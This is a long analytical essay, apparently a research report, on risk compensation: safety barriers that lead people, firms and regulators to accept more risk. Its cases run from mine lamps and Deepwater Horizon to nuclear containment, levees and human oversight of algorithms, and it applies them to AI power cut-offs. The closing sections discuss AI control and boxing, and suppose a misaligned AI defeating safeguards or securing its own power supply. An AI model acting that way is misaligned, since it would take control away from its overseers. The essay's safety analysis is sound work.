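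The lamp probably did lead owners to take more risk, but nobody can say whether that cancelled 50% or 150% of its safety benefit. It is clearer that the owners sold the extra coal while the miners faced most of the extra danger. An AI developer that relied on a power cut-off to release a riskier model would likewise gain from the release while other people faced most of the extra danger.

### Child-resistant caps

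In 1972 the US government required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist Kip Viscusi examined the results in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He argued that the caps would protect children only if parents did not make the drugs easier to reach, for example by leaving off caps that were hard to open.

Viscusi found that the rate of aspirin poisoning among young children fell after 1972, but no faster than earlier trends would have predicted without protective caps. Bottles left open accounted for 41% of aspirin poisonings in 1972 and 49% in 1978. Meanwhile, poisonings from painkillers that did not need protective caps increased. Viscusi attributed about 3,500 extra poisonings a year to what he called the lulling effect, in which parents became less careful because they thought the government had made medicines safe.

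Viscusi described the same pattern in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985). Poisonings from products with safety caps showed no downward shift, and child poisonings from related products without caps increased. If he was right, less careful behavior offset about 100% of the caps' expected benefit for the products that had them, and more than 100% when related products are included.

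This result has the same weakness as Peltzman's, because it depends on a projected trend. FEE, a free-market organisation sympathetic to Viscusi's conclusion, notes that child poisonings had been falling since the 1950s. The increase in poisonings from other painkillers may also have a simpler explanation. Many families switched from aspirin to paracetamol during the 1970s, and more paracetamol in homes would lead to more poisonings even if parents were as careful as before.

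Government agencies reached a very different conclusion. Staff at the CPSC, the US regulator of consumer products, estimated that the caps had prevented about 700 child deaths from aspirin and prescription medicines since the early 1970s. They put the death rate up to 45% below what they would have expected without the rules. The CDC, the American public health agency, said in 1983 that both poisonings and deaths had dropped significantly since the caps were introduced. The CPSC was judging its own rules, and it also relied on a projection. But it counted deaths, while Viscusi counted poisonings, so both could be partly right if the caps limited how much medicine children swallowed.

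Even the open bottles are ambiguous evidence of risk compensation, because a parent with arthritis might leave a stiff cap off without feeling any safer. If the lulling effect caused the increase in poisonings from medicines without safety caps, that would be more worrying, because those parents would have been trusting a safeguard that wasn't there. An AI company proud of its power cut-off might similarly become careless about dangers the cut-off could not affect, such as theft of its models.

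### How organisations drift towards accidents

The parents Viscusi wrote about each decided how careful to be, but safety in a large organisation can decline without anybody deciding to take more risk. Rasmussen (1997) tried to explain how in *Risk management in a dynamic society*.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it runs out of money. If it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can manage. If it crosses the third, it is no longer operating safely and may have an accident.

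Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying slightly different ways of doing it. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. They would have no overall direction on their own, but managers favour the ones that save money and staff favour the ones that save effort. Both pressures push the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. A safety campaign can push it back, but only while the campaign continues.

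People might stop before they reached the boundary if they could see it. Defence in depth makes it harder to see, because when one safeguard lapses the others still prevent an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and needs them ten times a year. It should have an accident about once a century. If one safeguard stops working, it should have an accident about once a decade. Its staff may still work for years without seeing any difference and conclude that the missing safeguard was unnecessary.

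The safety of one department's work can also depend on what other departments have done. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about the ship's stability, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own part of the business cheaply, and none could easily see the combined effect. He thinks preventing the final mistake would only have postponed an accident in such a system, because another ordinary mistake would eventually have set it off.

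Rasmussen was therefore sceptical of attempts to improve safety by widening the margin. He expected people to adapt by using up the extra margin, as some drivers did with anti-lock brakes. If the new system also gave them less time to recover after a mistake, they could end up less safe than before. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

In Trammell's model of AI development, a developer considers a safeguard and chooses to build a more capable system. In Rasmussen's account, risk can increase without such a choice, through cutbacks that each seem reasonable to the people making them. For example, a testing team might shorten its checks because another team monitors the model after release. The monitoring team might leave a night shift unfilled because the data centre has a power cut-off, and the data centre's staff might postpone a drill because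 the model passed its tests.

Rasmussen based his account on decades of research in industry and on reports of major accidents. But accident reports are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the companies that drifted towards the boundary and turned back. His model explains how an offset could build up unnoticed, but does not estimate how large it usually is.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

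Rasmussen was concerned with what happens to safeguards over time. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether adding safeguards could do harm from the start. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites. He accepted that backups can make a system far more reliable if they are independent, but described three ways they can backfire.

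The first is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that the pilots could still steer if one or two failed. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three. More than a hundred people died in the crash landing. An additional safeguard can also introduce a common cause. A new guard at a nuclear site makes an outside attack harder, but he might be a thief who knows where the other guards stand.

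Sagan's second problem is shirking, when people put in less effort because they expect somebody else to catch any mistakes. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The first pilot mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The second was supposed to check the identification, but he allowed the attack to go ahead without clearly identifying the helicopters himself.

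Shirking can outweigh the benefit of a second guard. Suppose one guard working alone misses 10% of intruders. Two equally careful guards, working independently, would both miss an intruder only 1% of the time. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, both will miss 16%, and the site would be safer with one guard. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a theoretical paper, finds that adding members to a team always reduces the effort each one makes. Whether the team becomes less reliable depends on how much each member relaxes. If a small reduction in care saves each person a lot of work, they may relax only slightly, and the team can stay as reliable as before.

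The third problem, overcompensation, is risk compensation by an organisation. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings to hold in the hot gas. When NASA found that gas had damaged the first ring on earlier flights, managers kept flying, partly because they expected the second ring to hold. In January 1986 they launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning, although the engineers who built the boosters had initially advised against it. The cold stiffened the backup ring as well as the first, the joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died.

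These examples show that extra safeguards can backfire, but not how often they do. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though real guards may behave differently.

### The Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, owned by Transocean and drilling for BP. On 20 April 2010, its crew was preparing to leave a new well so that another facility could extract the oil later. Oil and gas rose up the well and exploded on the rig. Eleven people died, and about 4 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea.

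The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of seals and cutters on top of the well, nearly a mile underwater. Most of its parts were designed to close around the drill pipe. If everything else failed, two blades called the blind shear ram were supposed to cut through the pipe and seal the well completely.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) describes the "misplaced trust" of officials and many industry leaders in the blowout preventer as a fail-safe mechanism. A 2009 study had put the reliability of these devices at 99%, which fitted what the industry already believed. But its researchers had calculated this from the number of hours the devices were out of service, not from how often they stopped a blowout. They also predicted that a preventer with two blind shear rams would seal a well only about 70% of the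 time, and the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had only one.

The regulator had commissioned research from the consultancy West Engineering, which in 2002 found test results for seven blowout preventers. Five had cut the pipe in a workshop, but after allowing for the pressure of deep water, the figure was three out of six. The sample was tiny, but it did not support a figure of 99%. Two years later, the consultancy reported that only half of the companies accepting a new rig had asked for a cutting test.

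Meanwhile, the people running the well relaxed other precautions. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) says they pumped in seawater to replace the heavy drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas, even though repeated pressure tests had not shown that the cement at the bottom of the well was sound. They did not run a cement bond log, an instrument survey that could have checked some of the cement. Nobody on shore had to review the test results before the work continued. Less than a week before the blowout, BP also told Transocean it wanted to postpone maintenance on two rubber seals in the blowout preventer.

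The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council blamed the Deepwater Horizon blowout on a weak safety culture and a lack of "safety-driven decision making". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill blamed an overall failure of management. ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* quotes the commission's remark that BP and Transocean had saved "significant time (and money)". Neither investigation said that the companies took these risks because they trusted the blowout preventer.

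Trust in the barrier may have made these savings easier to accept, but cost pressure alone could also explain them. Similarly, BP might have postponed the maintenance because it thought the seals were reliable or simply because it wanted to avoid the delay. The case is therefore only suggestive evidence of risk compensation, though it is strong evidence of false reassurance.

The blowout preventer failed for several reasons. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) explains that once the mud was gone, the open preventer was the only physical barrier left, and that it depended mainly on people noticing the leak and closing the preventer in time. The crew had misread the pressure test and believed the cement was holding. Oil and gas flowed for almost an hour before the crew reacted. By then, gas had passed the preventer and was rising towards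 the rig.

After the explosion, an automatic system should have closed the blades. It had two control units, so that one could work if the other failed, but somebody had wired both incorrectly. In one, the mistake drained a battery and disabled the unit. In the other, it set two electrical coils against each other, which should have stopped the system from working, but a flat battery probably disabled one coil and allowed the other to work alone. CSB therefore concludes that the blades most likely closed that day. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council think it more likely that the blades closed only after an underwater robot triggered them during the next two days.

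Both investigations agree that the blades could not seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled off centre. CSB argues that the crew probably caused this by closing other parts of the preventer, which created a pressure difference that bent the pipe out of the blades' reach. If so, using one safeguard disabled another. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council find it more plausible that the weight of the pipe above caused the bend. They also think that working blades would probably not have prevented the explosion, because the gas was already past them, but would have made the spill much smaller.

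Routine tests could not have revealed most of this. The crew tested the parts they used every day, but neither regulations nor industry guidance required them to test the automatic emergency system. Companies tested the blades at the surface, on pipe that was hanging straight. The preventer signaled when it received a command from the crew, but it had no sensors to confirm that the blades had moved.

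### Giving credit for a barrier

Chemical and oil companies have a standard method for deciding how many safeguards they need, called layer of protection analysis. An analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, such as a pump failing, and then multiplies this by the chance that each layer of protection will fail when it is needed:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

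Here p₁ is the chance that the first layer fails, p₂ the chance that the second fails, and so on. If the answer is higher than the company's target, the company has to add or improve a layer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooling system of a chemical reactor fails once every ten years, and that the company will tolerate one explosion every 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. A separate system that floods the reactor with cold liquid fails one time in ten. The expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 explosions a year, or one every 10,000 years, which exactly meets the target.

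The company now adds a temperature alarm and trains an operator to stop the reactor when it sounds. It assumes that the alarm and operator together fail one time in ten, so the expected frequency falls to one explosion every 100,000 years, ten times better than the target. A manager notices that the company could save money by removing the flooding system. The calculated frequency would then be one explosion every 10,000 years, which still meets the target.

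But the alarm and the automatic shutdown use the same temperature sensor. Suppose a faulty sensor accounts for half of the cases in which the shutdown fails. In these cases, which make up 0.5% of cooling failures, the operator hears no alarm either. In another 0.5%, the shutdown fails for some other reason, and the operator fails to step in one time in ten. Both layers therefore fail in about 0.55% of cooling failures, rather than the 0.1% the company calculated.

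| Layers in place | Explosions on paper | Explosions with the shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and flooding | One in 10,000 years | One in 10,000 years |
| Shutdown, flooding and operator | One in 100,000 years | About one in 18,000 years |
| Shutdown and operator | One in 10,000 years | About one in 1,800 years |

The alarm made the reactor safer while the flooding system remained in place. After the company removed that system, the reactor was more than five times as dangerous as it had been without the alarm, so the removal offset well over 100% of the alarm's safety benefit.

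Removing the flooding system would have been consistent with the method if the layers had been independent. A company that always designs its plant to meet the target exactly will cancel all the benefit of each added layer, much as Wilde thought drivers did. Unlike drivers, the company has written down its target, so an inspector can at least check the calculation.

The method's rules are meant to keep this calculation accurate. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, allows an analyst to count a safeguard as a separate layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of both the original fault and the other layers, and can be tested and audited. The temperature alarm would fail the independence requirement because of the sensor.

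Analysts usually assume that a person responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, however good the training. They assume a failure rate that low only if the alarm is clear, the written procedure is simple and there is enough time to act. An emergency power cut-off that depended on a human decision could therefore reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most. If the response required four steps that each worked 90% of the time, it would fail about one time in three and reduce the risk only by a factor of about three.

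Testing matters because a standby device can break without anyone noticing. If such faults occur at a constant rate λ per year and the company tests the device every T years, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly λT/2. A cut-off that breaks once every 50 years on average would be broken about 1% of the time with yearly tests, and about 10% of the time with a test every ten years. The formula holds only if the tests find such faults, which the routine tests on the Deepwater Horizon did not. CSB also found that American offshore rules did not require companies to show that they had used ideas such as layers of protection.

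An AI developer could borrow these rules, but would struggle to estimate the values in the equation. A chemical company can use decades of records to estimate how often pumps fail, but nobody has such records for AI systems that try to escape human control. The multiplication is also valid only if the original fault does not affect the layers, and a misaligned AI might try to defeat them.

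## When regulators rely on a barrier

Regulators also have to decide how much to rely on a barrier, and they can overrate one as easily as a company can. American officials have faced this decision with nuclear reactors and rivers. Historians can use the nuclear records to compare what officials believed about a barrier with what they allowed because of it. Investigators could not make that comparison for BP.

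### Containment in place of distance

The US government put its first reactors far from any city so that an accident would expose few people to radiation. Electricity companies that later wanted reactors disliked this policy because long power lines are expensive. Designers offered them an alternative, the containment building, a sealed steel or concrete shell meant to hold in whatever escaped from the reactor. As Walker explains in *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nearly all American nuclear plants built after 1957 had one to compensate for being closer to people.

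This openly traded one safeguard for another, but nobody knew how much distance a containment building could replace. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to work it out. In 1959 its regulatory staff drafted siting rules that relied mainly on distance. Industry and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of expert advisers, thought them too rigid. The guidelines that took effect in 1962 instead encouraged companies to show that safety equipment could make up for a crowded site.

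In December 1962, Consolidated Edison applied to build the largest power reactor in the world at Ravenswood, in the New York borough of Queens. For a reactor that size, the AEC's sample calculation gave a minimum distance of 21.5 miles from the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. During the day, five million people were within five miles of Ravenswood. To compensate for the missing distance, the company proposed a concrete dome seven feet thick, with two steel linings and pumps to push any leak between them back inside.

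Harland Forbes, the company's chairman, argued that "either these plants are safe to build or they're not", however many people lived nearby. The regulatory staff disagreed. Their computer study found that an accident could expose people to more radiation than the guidelines allowed even if every safety system worked as planned. Members of the advisory committee also saw many ways for radioactive material to bypass the double shell. The company withdrew its application in January 1964. It said it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada instead, but Walker thinks the regulators' doubts played a major part.

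The staff then asked for a formal ban on reactors in large cities, and guessed that the AEC could lift the ban once companies had about ten years of experience with the new safety equipment. The commissioners refused, largely because they feared a ban would discourage the growth of nuclear power. The staff settled for an informal limit, opposing any large reactor with more people around it than Indian Point, a plant 24 miles from New York City. They used this limit to steer other companies away from crowded sites.

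Regulators therefore accepted more risk in one respect because they had a barrier. They licensed reactors at sites where they would otherwise have insisted on distance, though they did not let containment replace distance completely. The staff who had studied the equipment wanted to allow less of this substitution than the commissioners, who were also responsible for promoting the industry.

### Reactors that outgrew their containment

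A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive material is still decaying. The fuel can melt if a broken pipe lets the cooling water escape and the emergency cooling fails. Experts were confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold even then.

But in the late 1960s, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reactor designs grew from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, while operating experience was still limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. A bigger reactor produced more heat after shutdown, and its building had less room per megawatt to absorb the heat and pressure of an accident.

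The advisory committee started to have doubts in 1965. One of its members was David Okrent, a nuclear physicist who later wrote *On History of Evolution of LWR Safety in US*. He pressed the companies on what would happen if the steel vessel around the reactor core burst. In November the committee warned the AEC that such a failure was very unlikely but might breach the containment. The industry was scornful, and a spokesman for one manufacturer said he believed the chance of a massive failure was now zero.

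In the summer of 1966 the committee considered two new reactors, at Indian Point and at Dresden, Illinois. It expected no trouble with the Dresden reactor, because the AEC had already approved an identical one on the same site. But when members asked what would happen if the core melted, neither the electricity company nor the manufacturer had a satisfactory answer. The molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel, then through the concrete floor of the containment building and into the ground. Engineers called this the China syndrome, because the fuel would be heading down, as if toward China. The fuel might also cause a steam explosion that broke the building open.

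The committee approved both reactors on condition that the companies improve the emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter urging the AEC to develop, within about two years, designs that could survive a melted core even if the cooling failed. The commissioners thought the letter might alarm the public, so they asked the committee not to send it and set up a task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert. Ergen worried that its report would be too optimistic, since six of the task force's members came from industry. But the report, published in October 1967, conceded that nobody could be certain existing containment buildings would hold if the cooling failed and much of the core melted.

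Distance would still have protected people in such an accident, because its effect doesn't depend on the state of the core. But the molten fuel that containment was meant to hold could also destroy it. This had become a danger because reactors were several times more powerful than before, not because the buildings were weaker. A power cut-off could similarly lose its value as AI systems became more capable.

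Once the AEC had lost confidence in containment as a last line of defence, it relied mainly on preventing the core from melting, and therefore on emergency cooling. A vice-president of General Electric, which made reactors, suggested that better emergency cooling might allow "compensating adjustments" to the equipment that limited the effects of an accident. This was a direct request to relax one safeguard because another had improved. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, rejected it, saying that plants needed both kinds of equipment until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

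Emergency cooling soon looked doubtful too. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model core, let its cooling water escape through a break and pumped in emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests did not show that real systems would fail, because the model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one, and differed from a power reactor in other ways. The AEC still tightened its rules in June 1971, setting new limits on heat that would force some plants to run at lower power. In this case, officials demanded more caution after learning that a safeguard might be weaker than they had thought.

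They could not correct every earlier decision so easily. A company can reduce a reactor's power or add a pump, but it can't move the reactor to the countryside. Regulators therefore need to be surer of a barrier before they use it to justify a concession they can't reverse. The same is true of letting a developer publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

The AEC also had reasons to keep its doubts quiet. In 1965 its researchers estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 45,000 people. The agency suppressed this estimate for eight years, according to Energy Central's *Finally! Risk Analysis of Nuclear Power Generation (maybe)*. Its press release for the Ergen report omitted the findings, and it withheld the results of the cooling tests from the congressional committee that supervised it. An agency that has licensed dozens of plants relying on a barrier has a lot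 to lose by admitting that the barrier is weaker than expected. The public may therefore keep trusting the barrier long after experts have stopped.

### What containment did at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The emergency cooling started, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down. About half the core melted. The NRC reports that the accident nevertheless ended without a major release of dangerous radiation.

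The containment building deserves some of the credit because it held most of the radioactive material and withstood a hydrogen burn that raised the pressure inside to about half of what it was designed to withstand. Some radioactive gas still escaped, mainly because pipes had carried contaminated water to a neighbouring building. The advisory committee members who studied Ravenswood had worried about this kind of bypass 16 years earlier.

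In the accident, molten fuel reached the bottom of the steel vessel but did not burn through it. The containment building therefore never had to hold a molten core on its floor, which was what the committee had feared most in 1966. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors went without proper cooling for much longer, their cores melted, and their containments leaked.

Three Mile Island supports Beck's decision to keep both kinds of safeguard. Human error defeated the emergency cooling, on which regulators had come to rely, and the containment building, which they no longer fully trusted, then limited the harm. Nobody can calculate the overall offset for containment, because nobody knows where companies would have built their reactors without it, or whether they would have built coal plants instead. The record shows that officials traded away distance for a barrier they overrated, but not that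 people would have been safer without containment buildings.

### The levee effect

A levee is a bank of earth or concrete that stops a river from flooding the land beside it. Since the 1940s, geographers have warned that levees encourage people to build on that land, so more property is in danger when a levee fails. They call this the levee effect.

Researchers can measure extra building behind levees more easily than a change in a regulator's caution. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared American land behind new levees with land that had none, and found that the levees increased the rate of house-building by more than 50%. The effect weakened over time but was still visible decades later.

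*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* acknowledges that the extra building it measures is not the same as extra risk. Suppose a town floods once every 20 years on average and each flood does $100 million of damage, or $5 million a year. A levee cuts the frequency to once every 100 years, which reduces the expected damage to $1 million a year. If the number of houses then grows by half, the expected damage rises to $1.5 million a year, which offsets only 12.5% of the levee's benefit. The town would have to grow to five times its original size to cancel the whole benefit.

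The result is worse if the levee also makes each flood more destructive, since water that breaks through a levee can arrive suddenly and stay deep for longer. If each flood did three times as much damage, the levee would reduce the expected loss from $5 million to $3 million a year. If the number of houses also grew by half, the expected loss would be $4.5 million, offsetting 75% of the levee's benefit.

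Levees can reduce flood damage overall while raising the risk to some of the homes behind them. Researchers led by Nicholas Pinter of the University of California, Davis, studied the Sny levee system on the Mississippi. UC Davis reports that these levees prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, but that up to a third of the homes behind them face a higher risk of damage than they would without any levees. The researchers attribute the higher risk to the destruction a levee causes when it fails. The levee therefore adds this risk physically, and would do so even if nobody had built an extra house or become less careful.

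Levees can also move the danger to other people by pushing water towards the opposite bank, upstream or downstream. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, found that home values rose by 3% in areas that levees protected and fell by 1% in nearby areas where the levees increased the risk of flooding.

Some officials build levees because they want the land behind them developed. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016), Pinter says this was the purpose of the levees around Natomas, a neighbourhood of Sacramento, and that the profits went to the developers. If he is right, the authorities had weighed the value of the land and decided to use it, much as mine owners used the safety lamp to reach gassier coal. The extra building would then have been intended, rather than an unexpected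 response to a safety measure.

American flood rules explicitly relax other protections behind a levee, even though the levee only reduces the risk. If a levee meets federal standards for a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the government's maps stop treating the land behind it as a high-risk area. Homeowners with mortgages no longer have to buy flood insurance there, and new houses no longer have to meet the federal standards for high-risk areas, such as raised floors. But over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood bigger than the levee was designed for is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

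The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *The US Is Finally Curbing Floodplain Development, Research Shows* describes a study in which more than 75% of the jurisdictions made at least some real attempt to avoid building beside rivers and coasts. A few places, many of them in Florida and Louisiana, accounted for most of the increase in flood risk. The study covered flood plains in general, not only those behind levees, so it does not contradict Georgic and Klaiber. It suggests officials can resist pressure to build if they have other land and the local economy does not depend on being near the water.

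### Experiments on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It could serve as a backstop if countries failed to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Critics fear that just hearing about it will make people less willing to cut emissions. Psychologists and economists have tested directly whether it does.

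In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) ran an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. Participants could give up money to offset carbon emissions, so the researchers measured what people did as well as what they said. Those who had learned about particle spraying gave more than those who had not. They seem to have found the idea threatening and concluded that climate change must be serious if scientists were considering it.

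In an American experiment, *Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation* (2019), Raimi and colleagues gave people different descriptions of geoengineering. People told it was a major solution worried less about climate change and became less supportive of cutting emissions. Support also fell among people told it was disastrous. Describing it as a partial solution had less of this effect.

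In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Andrews, Delton and Kline studied the people who decide whether to use a backstop. They asked groups of players to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group acted as a policymaker and could use geoengineering, while the others chose how much to contribute to ordinary measures. These players kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they held back from using it, even though it would have left everyone better off.

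This last result is a warning for critics of AI safeguards as well as supporters, because a regulator who wrongly expected developers to become reckless might reject a useful power cut-off. Together, the experiments suggest that a government would do better to describe a cut-off as a partial measure than to announce that it can always unplug AI. But none involved real regulators, and many participants had probably never heard of the idea before. Opinions might change differently over years of debate.

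### Human oversight as a backstop

Many laws now require a person to check the decisions of an algorithm, such as a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Officials can rely on this human check as they would on a physical barrier, and Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that they do.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight the policies require. They tend to defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Second, as a result, requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so agencies adopt it without addressing its faults. The vendor and the agency can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

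Green and Kak (2021) point out in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* that this arrangement is odd, because agencies introduced these algorithms to make up for human weaknesses and then asked humans to make up for the algorithms' weaknesses. Working conditions make the job harder, since overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

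He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that experiments support the particular kind of oversight it plans. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This resembles the chemical industry's rule that an analyst may count a safeguard only if somebody can test and audit it.

Other researchers accept much of the evidence but draw a more hopeful conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He argues for designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, so that others check their work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough information about the situation,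 self-control and the right intentions. They think oversight fails when one of these is missing, and that a good rule could supply it.

Some evidence also suggests that overseers can catch mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault made a computer show wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the computer's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about each family, which may explain their success. Someone monitoring an AI system through readings the system supplies would not have this advantage.

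Green's evidence that oversight often works badly is stronger than his evidence that it leads governments to adopt worse algorithms. He infers the second claim from what the policies say and how officials defend them. Measuring that effect would require comparing the algorithms agencies adopted with and without an oversight rule.

European data protection law offers some support for his argument. It restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can try to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

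### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest ordinary rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
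- remain aware that they may trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with enough training, authority and support.

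These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses the problem that Green describes by requiring companies to help overseers resist the temptation to trust the machine. But a company can make an overseer aware of a bias without removing it. The article does not require experimental evidence that real overseers, working at normal speed, catch a given share of errors.

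Article 14 also does not let a company skip other precautions. The Act separately requires good data, accuracy, security and a system for managing risk. It also requires companies to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before turning to measures that control the remaining risks. As written, these rules are closer to Beck's insistence on both kinds of reactor safeguard than to accepting containment in place of distance.

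The AI Act comes closer to such an exchange in Article 6. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant danger and has only a minor role, such as preparing material for a human decision or improving work a person has already finished. Legislators therefore accepted fewer precautions where a person stays in charge. This may be reasonable, because a program that sorts documents is less dangerous than one that decides who gets a job. But the reassurance is false if the person simply approves whatever the program has prepared. Nobody can say how often that will happen, because the duties are still postponed.

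### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, limits the state's power to restrict how people own and use computers for lawful purposes. A restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is a difficult test to meet. The act also covers AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power station or a water system.

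An earlier version of the bill would have required the operator of such a facility to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required a fallback plan, reviewed and tested every year. The act as passed requires much less and does not include the shutdown switch. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy after it starts using the AI, and must consider recognised guidance such as the framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

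People who remember the earlier bill might therefore believe that a legal safeguard exists when it does not. An operator could still choose to install a manual control, and federal rules might require one in some industries, but a regulator cannot rely on this law to ensure that one is there.

The act is poor evidence that a backstop led legislators to accept more risk. They dropped the shutdown requirement and kept the right to compute, so their willingness to limit regulation does not seem to have depended on the requirement. The case would have resembled the AEC's decision to allow reactors closer to cities if legislators had kept the requirement and argued that it made the right safe.

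## Containment as a substitute for alignment

American regulators let companies build reactors closer to cities because containment buildings seemed to make up for the lost distance. An AI developer could similarly rely on containment to make up for poor alignment. It might release a system whose goals it does not understand because it believes people can always restrict the system or switch it off.

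Well before today's models existed, philosophers and computer scientists criticised the idea that containment could substitute for alignment. They relied on argument rather than experiment, and most of them imagined a sealed computer with a guard beside it. Only some of their objections apply to an AI that depends on human-run power plants and chip factories.

### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

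In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a superintelligent AI into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Motivation selection shapes what it tries to do, so it covers much the same ground as alignment. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, summarise his four kinds of capability control:

- boxing, which confines the AI physically or restricts the information going in and out
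- incentives, which make the AI depend on a reward that people control
- stunting, which means running the AI on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data
- tripwires, which shut the AI down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

AI's dependence on human labour is closest to an incentive, because the AI needs something that people supply. An emergency power cut-off is more like a tripwire, except that a person usually has to activate it. Bostrom objected to incentives because the AI might not trust people to deliver the reward. The same objection applies to infrastructure, since an AI that relied on people for electricity but doubted that they would keep supplying it would have a reason to secure its own supply.

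None of the four methods changes the AI's goals. If somebody opens the box, or the AI finds a way to do without the reward, the AI is as misaligned as before, and its developers may have made it much more capable in the meantime.

### Sealed computers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof singularity," in which AI systems design more intelligent successors, which design better ones in turn, all inside a simulated world. He suggested that developers start this way so they could watch how the systems behaved before deciding whether to give them access to the real world.

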